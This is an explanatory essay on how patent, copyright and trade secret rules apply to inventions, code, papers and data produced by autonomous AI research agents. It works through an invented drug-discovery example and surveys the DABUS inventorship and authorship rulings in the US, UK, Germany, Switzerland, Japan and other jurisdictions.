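# How patent, copyright and trade secret rules for AI-generated inventions shape incentives to build autonomous research agents

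## Patents, copyright, trade secrets and what research agents produce

Three branches of intellectual property law matter to research. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time. Copyright lets its owner stop others from copying a text, a program or a picture. Trade secret law lets a firm sue anyone who obtains its confidential information dishonestly. Nearly every patent system requires a human inventor, and most copyright systems require a human author, but trade secret law requires neither. These differences mattered little in practice when only people did research. Now that AI systems do some of it, the rules affect whether a company will pay to build such a system and whether anyone outside the company learns what the system found.

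### Research agents and one invented case

An autonomous research agent is an AI system that proposes hypotheses, plans and runs experiments or computations, and reports results with little human direction. Many researchers call roughly the same thing an "AI scientist". Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, use that term for agents that carry a project from hypothesis to result in a closed loop. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, would not use it for a program that only predicts protein structures, however useful, because it neither chooses experiments nor revises a hypothesis after seeing the results.

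King grades systems from 0 to 5 by how much of the work people still do. At level 2 a system links several tasks, but a person still does the selecting and approving. At level 3 it chooses and runs experiments by itself, within a question and a set of permitted actions that people fixed beforehand. At level 4 people supply only broad goals, resources, limits and review points, and at level 5 the system also chooses the problems. Systems that run much of the work themselves already produce quite different things. A-Lab synthesises inorganic materials, SAMPLE designs and tests proteins, and The AI Scientist, a 2024 program, writes machine-learning code and then a paper about it.

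Take an invented firm that wants a new drug. Its agent proposes 10,000 molecules against a named protein, tests 200 of them in an automated laboratory and returns one. A chemist at the firm runs the project, and her part in it differs between three versions of the story:

- In version A she only set the goal: find something that binds to this protein.
- In version B she chose the molecule and altered it.
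- In version C she specified the chemical scaffold (the core structure that all the candidates share) and the binding constraints in advance, and the agent worked within them.

Version A describes an AI-generated invention, whose decisive idea came from an AI system rather than a person. Version B looks like an AI-assisted invention, which a person conceived while using AI. *Getting the Innovation Ecosystem Ready for AI* (2024), a guide for policymakers from the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), describes a real project much like B. A Novartis system called JAEGER generated virtual anti-malarial molecules, and the company's scientists picked two, made them and confirmed in laboratory tests that they worked. WIPO treats JAEGER as an advanced tool because people set the problem and judged the answers.

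Versions A and C are both at about level 3 on King's scale, because in each the agent runs its own loop to answer a question that a person set. But the chemist in C specified much more of the final molecule in her instructions. Inventorship depends on where the idea came from, so we can't determine it from a system's level of autonomy.

### How the three rights work

The following comparison draws on WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* on patents and on copyright, its guide to trade secrets, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *What is Copyright?*

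| | Patent | Copyright | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | New, non-obvious and useful products and processes | The expression in a text, program or image, never the idea | Confidential information that has commercial value because it is secret |
| How to get it | File an application, which a national or regional office examines | Automatic once the work exists in lasting form | No filing; the holder must take reasonable steps to keep the secret |
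| How long it lasts | Generally 20 years from filing | At least 50 years after the author's death in most countries; in the US, life plus 70 years | As long as the information stays secret and valuable |
| What the holder must disclose | Enough for a skilled person to reproduce the invention | Nothing | Nothing, and disclosure ends the right |
| Does it stop someone who got there independently? | Yes | No | No |
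| Human maker required? | Yes, in nearly all countries | Yes, in most countries | No |

The patent is the strongest of these rights and the hardest to get. Its owner can stop even a rival who independently came up with the same invention. To qualify, the invention must be new compared with the prior art, meaning everything already public, and must not have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field (in Europe, it must involve an inventive step). The application must also describe the invention well enough for such a person to make and use it, a requirement called enablement. Patents stop at national borders, and no office grants a world patent, but international rules keep patent terms similar. World Trade Organization members must grant a term of at least twenty years from filing, according to *Patents*, from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

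Two details of patent procedure matter for research agents. First, many countries publish an application 18 months after filing, often before anyone knows whether the office will grant it. An applicant who is then refused has disclosed the invention without gaining a patent and can no longer protect it as a trade secret. Second, applicants must explain how to make the invention, but generally not how anyone came up with it. According to WIPO, they need not describe their experiments or their thinking, or state whether they used AI.

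Copyright is much easier to get than a patent but, for most research, protects much less. It prevents a rival from copying the text of the firm's paper about the molecule, but not from making the molecule. The U.S. Copyright Office excludes ideas, methods, concepts and discoveries from protection, and these include most of what a scientist would want to own.

Trade secret law regulates conduct and gives nobody an exclusive right over the information. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Trade secret policy* lists three elements: the information has economic value because others do not generally know it, others who cannot properly find it out would gain from it, and the holder makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. None of the three concerns who or what produced the information, and the holder can be a company from the start. But a competitor may lawfully work out the same information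 independently, or by buying the product and taking it apart. Someone who independently invents a process that a firm keeps secret can even patent it, as WIPO's *Trade Secrets* illustrates with a process for making a compound.

### Which right could cover which output

The molecule is the easy case for patent eligibility, because the U.S. Code allows a patent on any new and useful process, machine, manufacture or "composition of matter", and a chemical compound is plainly a composition of matter. The firm could also seek a patent on the method of making it. Secrecy protects the molecule poorly once the drug is on sale, since other chemists can analyse it. It suits the manufacturing method better, because the firm can sell the drug without revealing how it is made.

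Algorithms get weaker protection. Many countries refuse patents on mathematical methods and on computer programs as such, although some of them allow patents on programs with a technical character, and others do not apply that test. Copyright protects the wording of code as a literary work, but a competitor can write new code that does the same job. Companies therefore often rely on copyright for the version of a program they distribute and keep the human-readable source code secret. Mathematical proofs have the weakest protection, because the theorem itself cannot be patented and copyright covers only the written presentation of the proof. Secrecy would help only where a result has a commercial use that rivals have not noticed.

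Data raise a similar problem. KJK's *Who Owns AI-Generated Work?* (2026), an overview by a US law firm, cites the Supreme Court's *Feist* decision, which denied copyright to the facts in a telephone directory regardless of the work of collecting them. Binding measurements for 200 molecules are facts too. Copyright might protect a person's creative selection or arrangement of them, but anyone could still use the numbers once they were public.

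Copyright can protect a scientific paper to the extent that a person wrote it, but for the firm, publication mainly affects patents and trade secrets. It ends any trade secret in what the paper reveals and adds the molecule to the prior art, so in many countries the firm has to file for a patent before publishing. Some countries let applicants file after their own disclosure, usually within 6 to 12 months.

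The agent's logs also contain know-how, which may be the most valuable thing the run produced after the molecule itself. They record which 9,800 candidates the agent passed over without testing, how the 199 other tested molecules performed, and which settings worked. A list of failures can't be patented, but trade secret law covers it. WIPO calls it "negative information", and a competitor who had it could skip the same dead ends. KJK argues that trade secret law also suits prompt libraries and agent configurations, because their value lies in a method, which copyright does not protect. The firm can also patent the molecule and keep the logs secret.

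### Patentable, inventor, owner

Arguments about AI and patents often run together three questions that have separate answers.

Whether an invention is patentable depends mostly on the invention itself rather than on how someone arrived at it, so the same molecule is equally new and equally obvious in versions A, B and C. The United States chose this approach deliberately. *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (Cuntz, Fink and Stamm, 2024) recounts that American courts used to look for a "flash of creative genius", until the Patent Act of 1952 replaced that test with non-obviousness. The change made patents easier to get for routine work in large corporate laboratories. AI does affect patentability in one way, because more molecules may count as obvious if every skilled chemist has a capable agent, but that would be true in all three versions.

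In US law, inventorship depends on conception, the forming in a person's mind of a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Paying for the work or carrying out tests on instruction does not make someone an inventor, and a company cannot be one. The chemist did very different things in the three versions, so inventorship differs between them. In version A, the firm may hold a patentable molecule that has no inventor the law recognises.

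Ownership depends on employment and contract. US patent rights belong first to the inventor, who normally assigns them to the employer. If no person qualifies as the inventor, the contract has nothing to transfer, a gap that KJK warns standard assignment clauses do not close. In US copyright law, the work-made-for-hire doctrine treats the employer as the author of what its employees write on the job, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Basics* explains. A company can therefore be an author although it cannot be an inventor. But the doctrine does not cover text with no human author, because it requires an employee who created the work.

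Trade secret law does not require the chain, so in version A the firm can own the molecule's structure as a secret on the day the agent reports it.

### Why states grant exclusivity

Exclusivity, the power to stop others from using an invention, lets the owner charge more and shuts out people who could copy the invention cheaply. Despite these drawbacks, economists and lawyers defend patents on three main grounds.

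The oldest argument for patents is that they reward inventing. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that inventions suffer from a market failure because many people can use one at the same time and the inventor cannot easily stop them. If copyists can sell the result without paying for the research, fewer people will pay for research. Cuntz and colleagues call this the appropriability dilemma and stress that patents are only one way to address it. In surveys, electronics firms tend to rate being first to market highest, while firms in the life sciences rely most on patents.

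The cost of testing an invention, getting it approved, making it and selling it (the commercialisation cost) can be far larger than the cost of finding it (the invention cost). Tomašev and colleagues cite an estimate of about $2.6 billion to bring a new drug to market, much of it for clinical trials, and describe a molecule that an agent proposes as a starting point for validation that can take a decade. A rival who waits for the trials to succeed and then copies the drug avoids nearly all of that cost. Some countries extend a drug patent beyond 20 years to make up for time lost to regulatory approval, which makes much more sense as payment for the trials than as a reward for the idea.

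The third ground is disclosure. Without patents, an inventor might keep an invention secret forever, so the state offers a temporary right in exchange for a public description. Others can learn from the description at once, avoid repeating the work, look for a way around the claims, and use the invention freely when the patent expires.

With human inventors, the three grounds for patents usually apply together, so few people had reason to ask which one justified a patent. Research agents affect each ground differently. An agent that makes ideas easier to produce weakens the case for rewarding them, but trials cost as much as before, and the public has as much to gain from a description of a machine's molecule as from a description of a chemist's. Cuntz and colleagues similarly separate the legal question from the economic one. The legal question is whether people will contribute too little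 to an invention for existing patent law to cover it. The economic question is whether AI will make research and development so cheap that nobody needs a patent to pay for it. A yes to the legal question does not imply a yes to the economic one.

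## Who can be named as inventor, country by country

Version A of the molecule story, in which the chemist sets a goal and the agent does the rest, resembles real court cases. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has spent years asking patent offices to accept that a machine made two inventions by itself. He calls the machine DABUS, short for Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience. One invention is a food or drink container with a fractal wall, and the other is a light beacon for attracting attention in an emergency.

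Thaler filed for both in the UK in late 2018. In September 2019 he added an international application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT), which lets an applicant use one filing to seek patents in many countries. He named DABUS as the inventor and claimed the patents himself on the ground that he owned DABUS. The ownership claim matters more to a company, because a patent owned by its agent would be of little use to it.

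Stephen Thaler told the UK office that DABUS had received only general training, that he had not built it to solve any particular problem, and that the machine itself had noticed that its output was new. The Swiss patent office later argued that this was technically impossible. But the UK office had no power to challenge an applicant's statement of fact, and Lord Kitchin, who wrote the UK Supreme Court's judgment, stressed that nobody had investigated Thaler's account. The British judges were in effect deciding who the inventor would be if a machine did invent something alone.

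### Refusals, and what the judges left open

The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, ruled against Thaler in *Thaler v. Vidal* in August 2022, and the US Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2023. *Patentability of Synthetic Creativity* (Wang, 2025) explains the reasoning. The Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual", which the judges read in its ordinary sense of a human being. An inventor must also sign an oath or declaration, and the judges rejected the one Thaler had signed on DABUS's behalf. Thaler also argued that the way an invention came about should not count against it. The judges answered that inventorship is a separate requirement from non-obviousness and the other conditions for a patent. They did not rule on inventions that people make with the help of AI.

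In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that an inventor must be a natural person. It also rejected Thaler's argument that he was entitled to a patent because he owned the machine. Thaler relied on accession, an old property rule under which the owner of a tree, for example, owns its fruit. The judges held that the rule does not apply to inventions, because they are not tangible property. The Patents Act 1977 sets out completely who may receive a patent, and every route starts from a human inventor. Owning a machine is not one of the routes, so the firm in version A could not get a UK patent simply by owning the agent. The judges said they were interpreting the 1977 Act, not deciding whether the law ought to protect what autonomous machines produce.

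The European Patent Office's Legal Board of Appeal refused in December 2021 to accept DABUS as an inventor, but said it knew of no case law preventing the owner or user of a machine from naming themselves as inventor. In Australia, a single federal judge accepted in 2021 that an AI system could be an inventor, but the Full Federal Court reversed that ruling in April 2022 and the High Court declined to hear an appeal. The Full Federal Court said that nobody had explored whether the container had a human inventor. Courts in Taiwan and New Zealand also ruled against Thaler.

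Canada's commissioner of patents refused Thaler's application on 5 June 2025, according to Law360 Canada's *Canadian Intellectual Property Office rules AI cannot be inventor*. GreyB's *Thaler Challenges Refusal to Recognize AI as an Inventor on a Patent* (2025) reports that inventorship was the only ground for refusal and that Thaler has appealed to the Federal Court.

South Africa did grant a patent. *Who can be an inventor?*, a note from the Swiss university USI, describes the South African office as the only one to have recognised DABUS as an inventor, but I think "recognised" is too strong a word.

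The South African patent office does not examine what a PCT applicant states about inventorship, so nobody there decided whether an AI can be an inventor, according to *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025), a post on the intellectual property law blog IPKat.

### Germany: the person who caused the machine to invent

Thaler offered the German courts four versions of his form:

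- DABUS as inventor, care of Thaler
- no inventor at all
- Thaler as inventor, with a sentence added to the patent description stating that DABUS created the invention
- Thaler as inventor, "who prompted the artificial intelligence DABUS to generate the invention"

In June 2024 Germany's highest civil court rejected the first three versions of Thaler's inventor designation and accepted the fourth. According to the Federal Court of Justice's *DABUS* (2024), the third version left it unclear whether Thaler was the inventor, while the fourth presented DABUS as a means he had used. The English translation uses the word "prompted", which could mislead a reader who thinks of typing a request into a chatbot. The German text, the Bundesgerichtshof's *DABUS* (2024), uses *veranlasst*, which means "caused" or "induced".

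The judges applied an existing German rule on joint inventors. A person's contribution must have significantly influenced the overall success, but it need not be inventive in its own right. It doesn't count if the person was merely following someone else's instructions. The judges declined to say which of these contributions would be enough when an AI system is involved: making, owning or possessing the system, programming or training it specially, starting the search, or checking and selecting among its results. The chemist in version A started the search, so she could argue in Germany that she is an inventor, but she has no ruling in her favour.

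The decision rests on the factual premise that no system yet searches for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence. Some of the literature the judges cited for this dates from 2019. Research agents have become far more independent since then, but the premise is hard to falsify because somebody always builds the agent and somebody switches it on. If either act is enough to make a person the inventor, almost every machine's invention has a human inventor in Germany. If the judges meant influence more closely tied to the particular solution, version A could still fail.

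They also left open whether using AI could make a result obvious, and said that naming an inventor does not depend on whether the invention is patentable.

### Switzerland: the person who recognised the invention

A year later the Swiss Federal Administrative Court went further and found that Thaler was an inventor (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2025). The court surveyed a dispute among scholars about which person counts as the inventor. Some favour whoever assembled the data, others the user who put the problem to the system, and most the person who sees the output and recognises a patentable invention in it. The judges found the majority view understandable, because under patent law the result matters rather than how it was reached, and people can patent things they find by accident. They were not persuaded that paying for the system makes anyone an inventor.

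Both sides agreed that Thaler had supplied data, trained DABUS and passed the result to his patent attorneys. The judges concluded from that last step that he had recognised a protectable invention himself, and that his contributions together were enough. This inference is rather weak, since a person can forward something that a machine has already marked as new, which is what Thaler had told the British had happened. He won only his third choice of outcome and had to pay five sixths of the court costs.

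The Federal Administrative Court's press release, *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025), states the test for inventorship more firmly than the judgment does. According to the press release, a person is an inventor if they contribute substantially to the data processing, recognise the result as patentable and apply for protection. The judgment leaves the minimum contribution largely open and finds inventorship likely where one person made several relevant contributions. The ruling could be appealed to the Federal Supreme Court.

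Thaler built, trained and ran his own machine, which most firms will not have done. If the drug company licenses its agent, the developer's engineers trained it, and the chemist only ran it and read the report. The Swiss judges did not decide whether recognising the result is enough on its own to make someone an inventor. Their reasoning might even let the developer's engineers claim to be co-inventors, so the company would want a contract that deals with this before the agent finds anything valuable.

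### Britain: the same man, refused

Two days after losing in the UK Supreme Court, Thaler tried naming himself as inventor in Britain too. He filed a new form for a related application, with a statement that DABUS had conceived the inventions autonomously and that he was not an inventor "under traditional criteria". In *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), the High Court judge found the naming "obviously defective" because Thaler's own papers contradicted it.

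Thaler therefore counts as the inventor of the same machine-generated container in Switzerland but not in Britain. The Swiss judges considered what he had done, while the English judge considered what he had written on the form and submitted with it. The English judge knew of the German and Swiss decisions but noted that they arose under different legislation, and he declined to say how much a person must contribute to an AI-generated invention. In November 2025 the High Court refused Thaler permission to appeal, but he could still ask the Court of Appeal directly.

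During the Supreme Court hearing, Lord Kitchin asked the office's barrister what would have happened if Thaler had named himself as the inventor. The barrister answered that the office would not have objected, because it doesn't check whether a plausible inventor named in an application is the actual one. Lord Kitchin also wrote that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

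### The United States: a definite idea in a person's mind

US law sets a stricter standard than the German and Swiss decisions because it requires conception. Wang cites *Burroughs Wellcome*, a 1994 Federal Circuit ruling that a general goal or research plan is not enough for conception. The US patent office's November 2025 guidance applies the ordinary conception test to work done with AI.

In version B the chemist altered the molecule, so she can point to a final structure she had in mind. In version C she fixed the scaffold and the binding constraints, which is much more than a goal but may still leave the complete molecule to the agent. In version A she had only a goal. Under the German decision she could at least argue that starting the search influenced its success, but that argument doesn't address the US test.

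A firm in version A might try one American doctrine. Sometimes an inventor can't have a definite idea until an experiment works, and the courts then treat conception and reduction to practice (making the invention work) as happening together. The firm could argue that the chemist conceived the molecule when she read the successful results. This argument probably fails. American courts require inventors to recognise and appreciate what they have made, but only in addition to having the idea. Someone who reads a good patent also comes to understand the invention completely, but doesn't become an inventor by doing so. *Thaler v. Vidal* did not test the argument because Thaler never claimed to be the inventor.

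Wang writes that the UK and the US both require an inventor to have made a real contribution to the inventive concept, while the requirement in Germany and the rest of the EU is largely formal. That seems right about the law, but the patent offices behave much more alike when an applicant files. Wang notes that American officials and judges don't usually examine a claimed contribution unless a co-inventor disputes it. So the American rule matters mainly when somebody later challenges the patent and the firm could lose it.

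### Japan: no human inventor, no patent

Unlike the German judges, Japan's courts accepted that an invention could have no human inventor, but they held that the Patent Act does not protect such an invention. The Japan Patent Office told Thaler in July 2021 to replace DABUS with a person's name, and dismissed the application that October when he did not. The Tokyo District Court ruled against him in May 2024. According to Japan's account to WIPO, the court relied partly on the Intellectual Property Basic Act, which describes inventions as products of human creative activity.

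The Intellectual Property High Court upheld that judgment on 30 January 2025. Okumura (2025) explains in *No AI Inventors* that, under the court's reading, the right to obtain a patent arises only when a natural person has made the invention. Thaler objected that the rule would push applicants to name false inventors. The judges acknowledged that this might happen but called it a gap for the legislature to fill. SOFTIC, a Japanese foundation concerned with software law, reported that Japan's Supreme Court dismissed the final appeal on 4 March 2026.

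When an AI agent finds a new molecule, Japan's inventorship rules are stricter than Germany's on paper. A Japanese firm that admits no person made the invention cannot apply for a patent, while a German firm can apply on the same facts by describing its chemist as the person who caused the agent to find the molecule.

### China, South Korea and India

China's patent examination guidelines, as revised from January 2024, forbid applicants to name an AI system as inventor. The regulations under its Patent Law define an inventor as a person who made a creative contribution to the substantive features of the invention. They exclude anyone who only organised the work, provided facilities or did auxiliary tasks, so a project leader in version A, who did little except organise, would probably not qualify. But Chinese examiners do not ordinarily check whether the named person meets the definition.

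South Korea's patent office refused to accept DABUS as an inventor in 2022. The Seoul Administrative Court upheld the refusal in 2023, as did the Seoul High Court in May 2024, and Thaler then appealed to the Supreme Court. Under Korean case law, an inventor should have contributed substantively to the technical idea, and a person who only set a general task would struggle to meet that standard.

India's Patents Act gives the right to apply to the "true and first inventor". *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions* (Singh, Sareen and Joshi, September 2026) groups India with the US and the EU as places where only a natural person qualifies as an inventor, and where people who contribute to AI-assisted inventions can still claim rights. India has no ruling like the German or Swiss one from which a firm could judge how small that contribution can be.

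### Who could object

The German judges held that it is not the patent office's job to check whether the named person is really the inventor. Anyone who believes they are the true inventor can sue to take over the application and correct the name. This works well enough between colleagues, but when an agent did the inventing, there may be no human inventor with a reason to sue.

Under the PCT rules, as the Swiss judges applied them, a national office may demand evidence about the inventor only if it reasonably doubts what the applicant stated. Thaler gave every office a reason for doubt by naming DABUS on the form, but an office would have no such reason if a firm named the chemist and left out the agent.

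### Reform proposals

Japan has come closest to treating AI inventorship as a matter for new legislation. The High Court judges called the protection of AI inventions a question of industrial policy that needs a broad view of the economic effects, and an expert subcommittee that advises the Japan Patent Office began discussing AI and the patent system in late 2024. In its note on the final ruling, SOFTIC also looks to the legislature to address the question. The English text uses "expected" where the Japanese expresses only a hope, so the note is weak evidence that a bill is coming.

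In the UK, the government consulted in 2021 and 2022 on widening the definition of inventor and on creating a new right for inventions devised by AI, and decided to leave patent law unchanged for the time being. The English judge in Thaler's 2025 case raised the narrower idea of requiring applicants to identify AI-generated inventions, but said this was not for him to decide. IPKat likewise points out that without such a duty, the patent office has no basis for treating other applicants as it treated Thaler.

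The Swiss government reviewed AI regulation in February 2025 and found no need to change patent law. It took the rapid growth in applications for AI-based inventions as a sign that the system works. But applications would also grow if firms routinely named inventors who had contributed little, so the growth doesn't show whether the system works.

### The rules side by side

The last column of the table assumes version A.

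| Country or office | Who may appear as inventor | Human contribution needed | Does the office check? | Effect on a firm whose agent worked almost alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Natural person | Conception of the complete invention | Rarely, unless someone disputes it | Probably no valid patent |
| United Kingdom | Natural person | Must be the "actual deviser"; minimum undecided for AI | Only for obvious defects | Refusal if the firm credits the agent alone; a plausible human name passes |
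| European Patent Office | Natural person | No threshold set in the DABUS case | Not whether the name is correct | A human name passes; national courts may later dispute entitlement |
| Germany | Natural person, including one who caused the AI to generate the invention | Significant influence on the overall success; minimum undecided | No, if the naming is clear and consistent | Can name the person who ran the agent, even while mentioning the agent |
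| Switzerland | Natural person | Several contributions suffice, such as training plus recognising the result | Only on reasonable doubt | Good prospects if its staff trained the agent; unclear if it licensed the agent |
| Japan | Natural person | A person must have made the invention | Refuses a machine's name; false human names left to the legislature | No patent if no person invented |
| China | Natural person | Creative contribution to the substantive features | Not ordinarily | Organising the project is not enough |
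| South Korea | Natural person | Substantive contribution to the technical idea | Refuses a machine's name | Probably no valid patent |
| India | Natural person | A human contribution; minimum undecided | Applicant declares the inventor | Uncertain |
| Australia | Natural person | Undecided for AI | Refuses a machine's name | Uncertain; no patent with the agent as inventor |
| South Africa | DABUS appears on a granted patent | Untested | No, for PCT applications | Grant possible, but no court has tested one |

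## Copyright in the papers, code and data that agents write

Copyright gives the drug company almost no control over a molecule that its agent finds, because a rival can make the molecule without copying a sentence of the agent's paper. But the agent also wrote programs to run the laboratory robots and analyse their readings, documentation for those programs, and a long internal report. A rival who got hold of the programs could run them. Copyright matters more for this material because the main threat to it is copying, which copyright stops.

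Countries differ much more on who owns the papers, code and data that AI agents write than on who counts as an inventor. American law gives nobody a copyright in text or code that a machine wrote alone. British law treats a person as the author, and Ukraine has created a separate right for such material.

### Thaler's picture

Stephen Thaler also brought the leading American case on copyright. In 2018 he applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture he said a computer algorithm had created autonomously. He named his "Creativity Machine" as the author and himself as the owner. The U.S. Copyright Office refused, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* on 18 March 2025.

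The judges relied on provisions of the Copyright Act that make no sense for a machine. The length of a copyright generally depends on when the author dies, the author's widow or children can then exercise certain rights, and an application must state the author's nationality. Thaler also argued that the picture was a work made for hire, but the judges rejected this because of the same human-authorship requirement, according to Reed Smith's *DC Circuit Affirms AI Cannot Be Author Under Copyright Act*.

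Thaler then asked the Supreme Court whether a work can have copyright without a "direct, traditional authorial contribution" by a person. The justices declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026). The refusal sets no precedent, so the Court could still take up the question in another case.

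The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether a person who builds and uses a machine is the author of its output, which is the question that matters most to a firm with an agent. Thaler made that argument in court, but he had given it up before the Copyright Office, so the judges did not consider it, according to The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works* (2026). His American patent case left open the same question about inventorship.

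### Prompts, specifications and code

On 29 January 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office stated that copyright can protect AI output only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). This can happen when a person's own work remains visible in the output, or when a person creatively arranges or changes what the system produced.

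The U.S. Copyright Office's position is that prompts alone are not enough to secure copyright in AI output because they don't give users sufficient control, "given current generally available technology" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025). The Office tested this by prompting an image generator for a cat in a robe. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the system chose the cat's breed, pose and expression by itself and added a stray human hand.

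The Office based this conclusion on the technology available in early 2025. A coding agent can follow a detailed specification much more closely than an image generator follows a description, so a programmer who specifies every function might have a better claim to authorship. But American courts refuse copyright when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. A more detailed specification leaves fewer ways to write the code, so the code the programmer controls most closely may not qualify for copyright.

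Older cases about people who had others do the work also weigh against her. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), the court held that a woman who described her company's needs to programmers was not an author of the program they wrote. In *Andrien* (1991), the court decided that a man could be the author of a map prepared by a printing firm because he had directed the work in specific detail and the firm only had to transcribe it, which is far less than a research agent does.

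The government cited both cases in *Allen v. Perlmutter*, which will probably produce the first American court ruling on prompts. Jason Allen won a Colorado State Fair art competition in 2022 with an image from the generator Midjourney. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), he entered prompts at least 624 times, chose a result, corrected details in Photoshop and enlarged the image. The Office offered to register his own changes if he excluded the generated image from his claim. He declined and sued in September 2024.

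Allen argues that his more than 600 prompts, which shaped the image's genre, tone and composition, easily meet copyright's low standard of originality, and that the Office is policing how artists work. The Office answers that Midjourney does not treat prompts as direct instructions. On that view, the 624 attempts show how little each prompt controlled the image. The Office seems to have the better argument about Midjourney, but its argument may be weaker for an agent that does what its user asks.

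The ruling could also be narrow. Judges defer to the Office's findings of fact, so they could uphold its refusal because of how Midjourney works and say little about other systems. McBrayer, a law firm, expected a decision in the second or third quarter of 2026, but the most recent dated account, Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), says the case was still pending on 28 May.

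A newer lawsuit challenges the Copyright Office's refusal to register *Suryast*, an image Ankit Sahni made by giving an app his own photograph, a second picture to imitate and a setting for how strongly to imitate it. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* treats the case as a parallel to Allen's. A scientist who gives an agent her own draft or figures and gets back a finished paper resembles Sahni more than Allen, because her own expression went in at the start.

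In the meantime, firms can get narrow registrations. The Copyright Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI material by January 2025, and a year later it reported that the total was in the thousands. One is a novel that Elisa Shupe made with ChatGPT, and her registration covers only the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the generated text. A scientist who reorganised an agent's report might get the same protection. She could then stop a rival from reprinting the report, but probably not from reusing individual paragraphs.

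### Britain and India: an author by law

Section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives copyright to a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work even when it has no human author. It treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for creating the work as the author, and protection lasts 50 years from creation. The rule covers an agent's code as well as its reports. According to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the author of a general-purpose system's output is usually whoever entered the prompt. In version A of the molecule story, the chemist may have no claim to be the inventor, but she or her company could be the author of everything the agent wrote about the molecule.

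In 1988 the UK government wanted people to invest in AI with confidence. It had statistical data, weather maps and the outputs of expert systems in mind. These are much closer to a research agent's work than the pictures that dominate today's lawsuits.

Later case law exposed a flaw in section 9(3). The section covers only original works, and to decide originality judges now ask whether a work is its author's own intellectual creation and shows a "personal touch". It is hard to see how a work without a human author could meet that test. The UK government thinks a court would be unlikely to conclude that the section never applies, but no judge has explained how it could apply.

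The government consulted on the rule from December 2024 to February 2025 and said it would prefer to remove the rule unless the responses showed clear benefits. Of those who answered the online questions, 78% opposed keeping the protection. Many of them were creators who don't want to compete with machine-made work, so the percentage is weak evidence about research. OpenAI gave a more useful response, saying that removal would not affect it because it does not claim copyright in what its systems produce.

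In March 2026 the government proposed to remove the protection in section 9(3) unless evidence of its value appears, while keeping copyright for works that people make with AI assistance. Section 9(3) remains law until Parliament repeals it. Repeal would not affect copyright in films and sound recordings, which producers get whether or not anyone was creative, so a firm could still own the copyright in an agent's microscope footage, for example.

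The government's economic argument is that nobody needs an incentive to produce something that costs almost nothing. This fits images better than research, but it also applies to the text of research reports. An agent's report on 200 molecules used up laboratory time and chemicals, but that money paid for the measurements, which copyright would not protect anyway. The wording itself cost little. The government also notes that the US and China attract more AI investment without such a rule, but this is weak evidence because the three countries differ in many other ways.

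India similarly treats "the person who causes the work to be created" as the author of a computer-generated work. Thaler applied there for the same picture, this time naming DABUS as the author. The Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026) records that officials at a hearing invited him to put his own name on the form and he declined.

The Registrar rejected the application on 31 August 2026. Intepat's *DABUS Denied Copyright Authorship in India* reports that he held that DABUS could not be the author because it is not a legal person, and that on the facts Thaler had pleaded, Thaler had caused the work to be created. Thyagarajan, writing for the legal news site Bar and Bench, reports that the Registrar also accepted that AI-generated work can be original. An Indian firm that names its chemist as the person who caused the agent's report to be created can now cite the Registrar's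 reasoning, although his order does not bind the courts. This test for authorship closely resembles the German test for inventorship.

### China and Ukraine

Chinese law has no special rule for computer-generated works, so judges ask whether a person made enough of the choices. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court protected an image that a man surnamed Li made with Stable Diffusion, because he had determined some of its details through his prompts. Another Chinese court awarded damages to a plaintiff who had generated an image and then edited it with software. The Zhangjiagang court in Jiangsu province denied protection to Midjourney pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs because the plaintiff could not show that her own choices had produced the particular images.

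Two Chinese cases from 2019 concern text, so they are closer to an agent's report. The Beijing Internet Court refused copyright in a report that a legal database program had generated automatically, because no natural person had created it, though the judges thought the program's user deserved some protection for the investment. A Shenzhen court protected a stock-market article written by Tencent's Dreamwriter software because Tencent's staff had chosen the data, the template and the conditions that triggered the article. An autonomous research agent makes most of those choices itself, so a firm's case in China weakens as its agent improves. The firm would also need records of what its staff chose.

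Ukraine avoids the question by granting a sui generis right, a special right outside ordinary copyright. Since January 2023 its copyright law has covered "non-original objects" that a computer program generates without a person's direct participation, if they differ from similar existing objects. The right belongs to the program's owner or licensed user and lasts 25 years. It includes the economic rights to control use but no moral rights, such as the right to be named as author. In Ukraine, the firm in version A would get a clear right to its agent's code and reports. The country's wartime economy makes it a poor test of whether such a right attracts investment.

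### Data the agent makes for itself

The EU has a property right in data that doesn't depend on creativity. Under the Database Directive of 1996, anyone who invests substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database can stop others from taking a substantial part of it for 15 years. The right doesn't require a human author and can belong to a company, but the holder must be based in the EU. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU, and the US has nothing equivalent.

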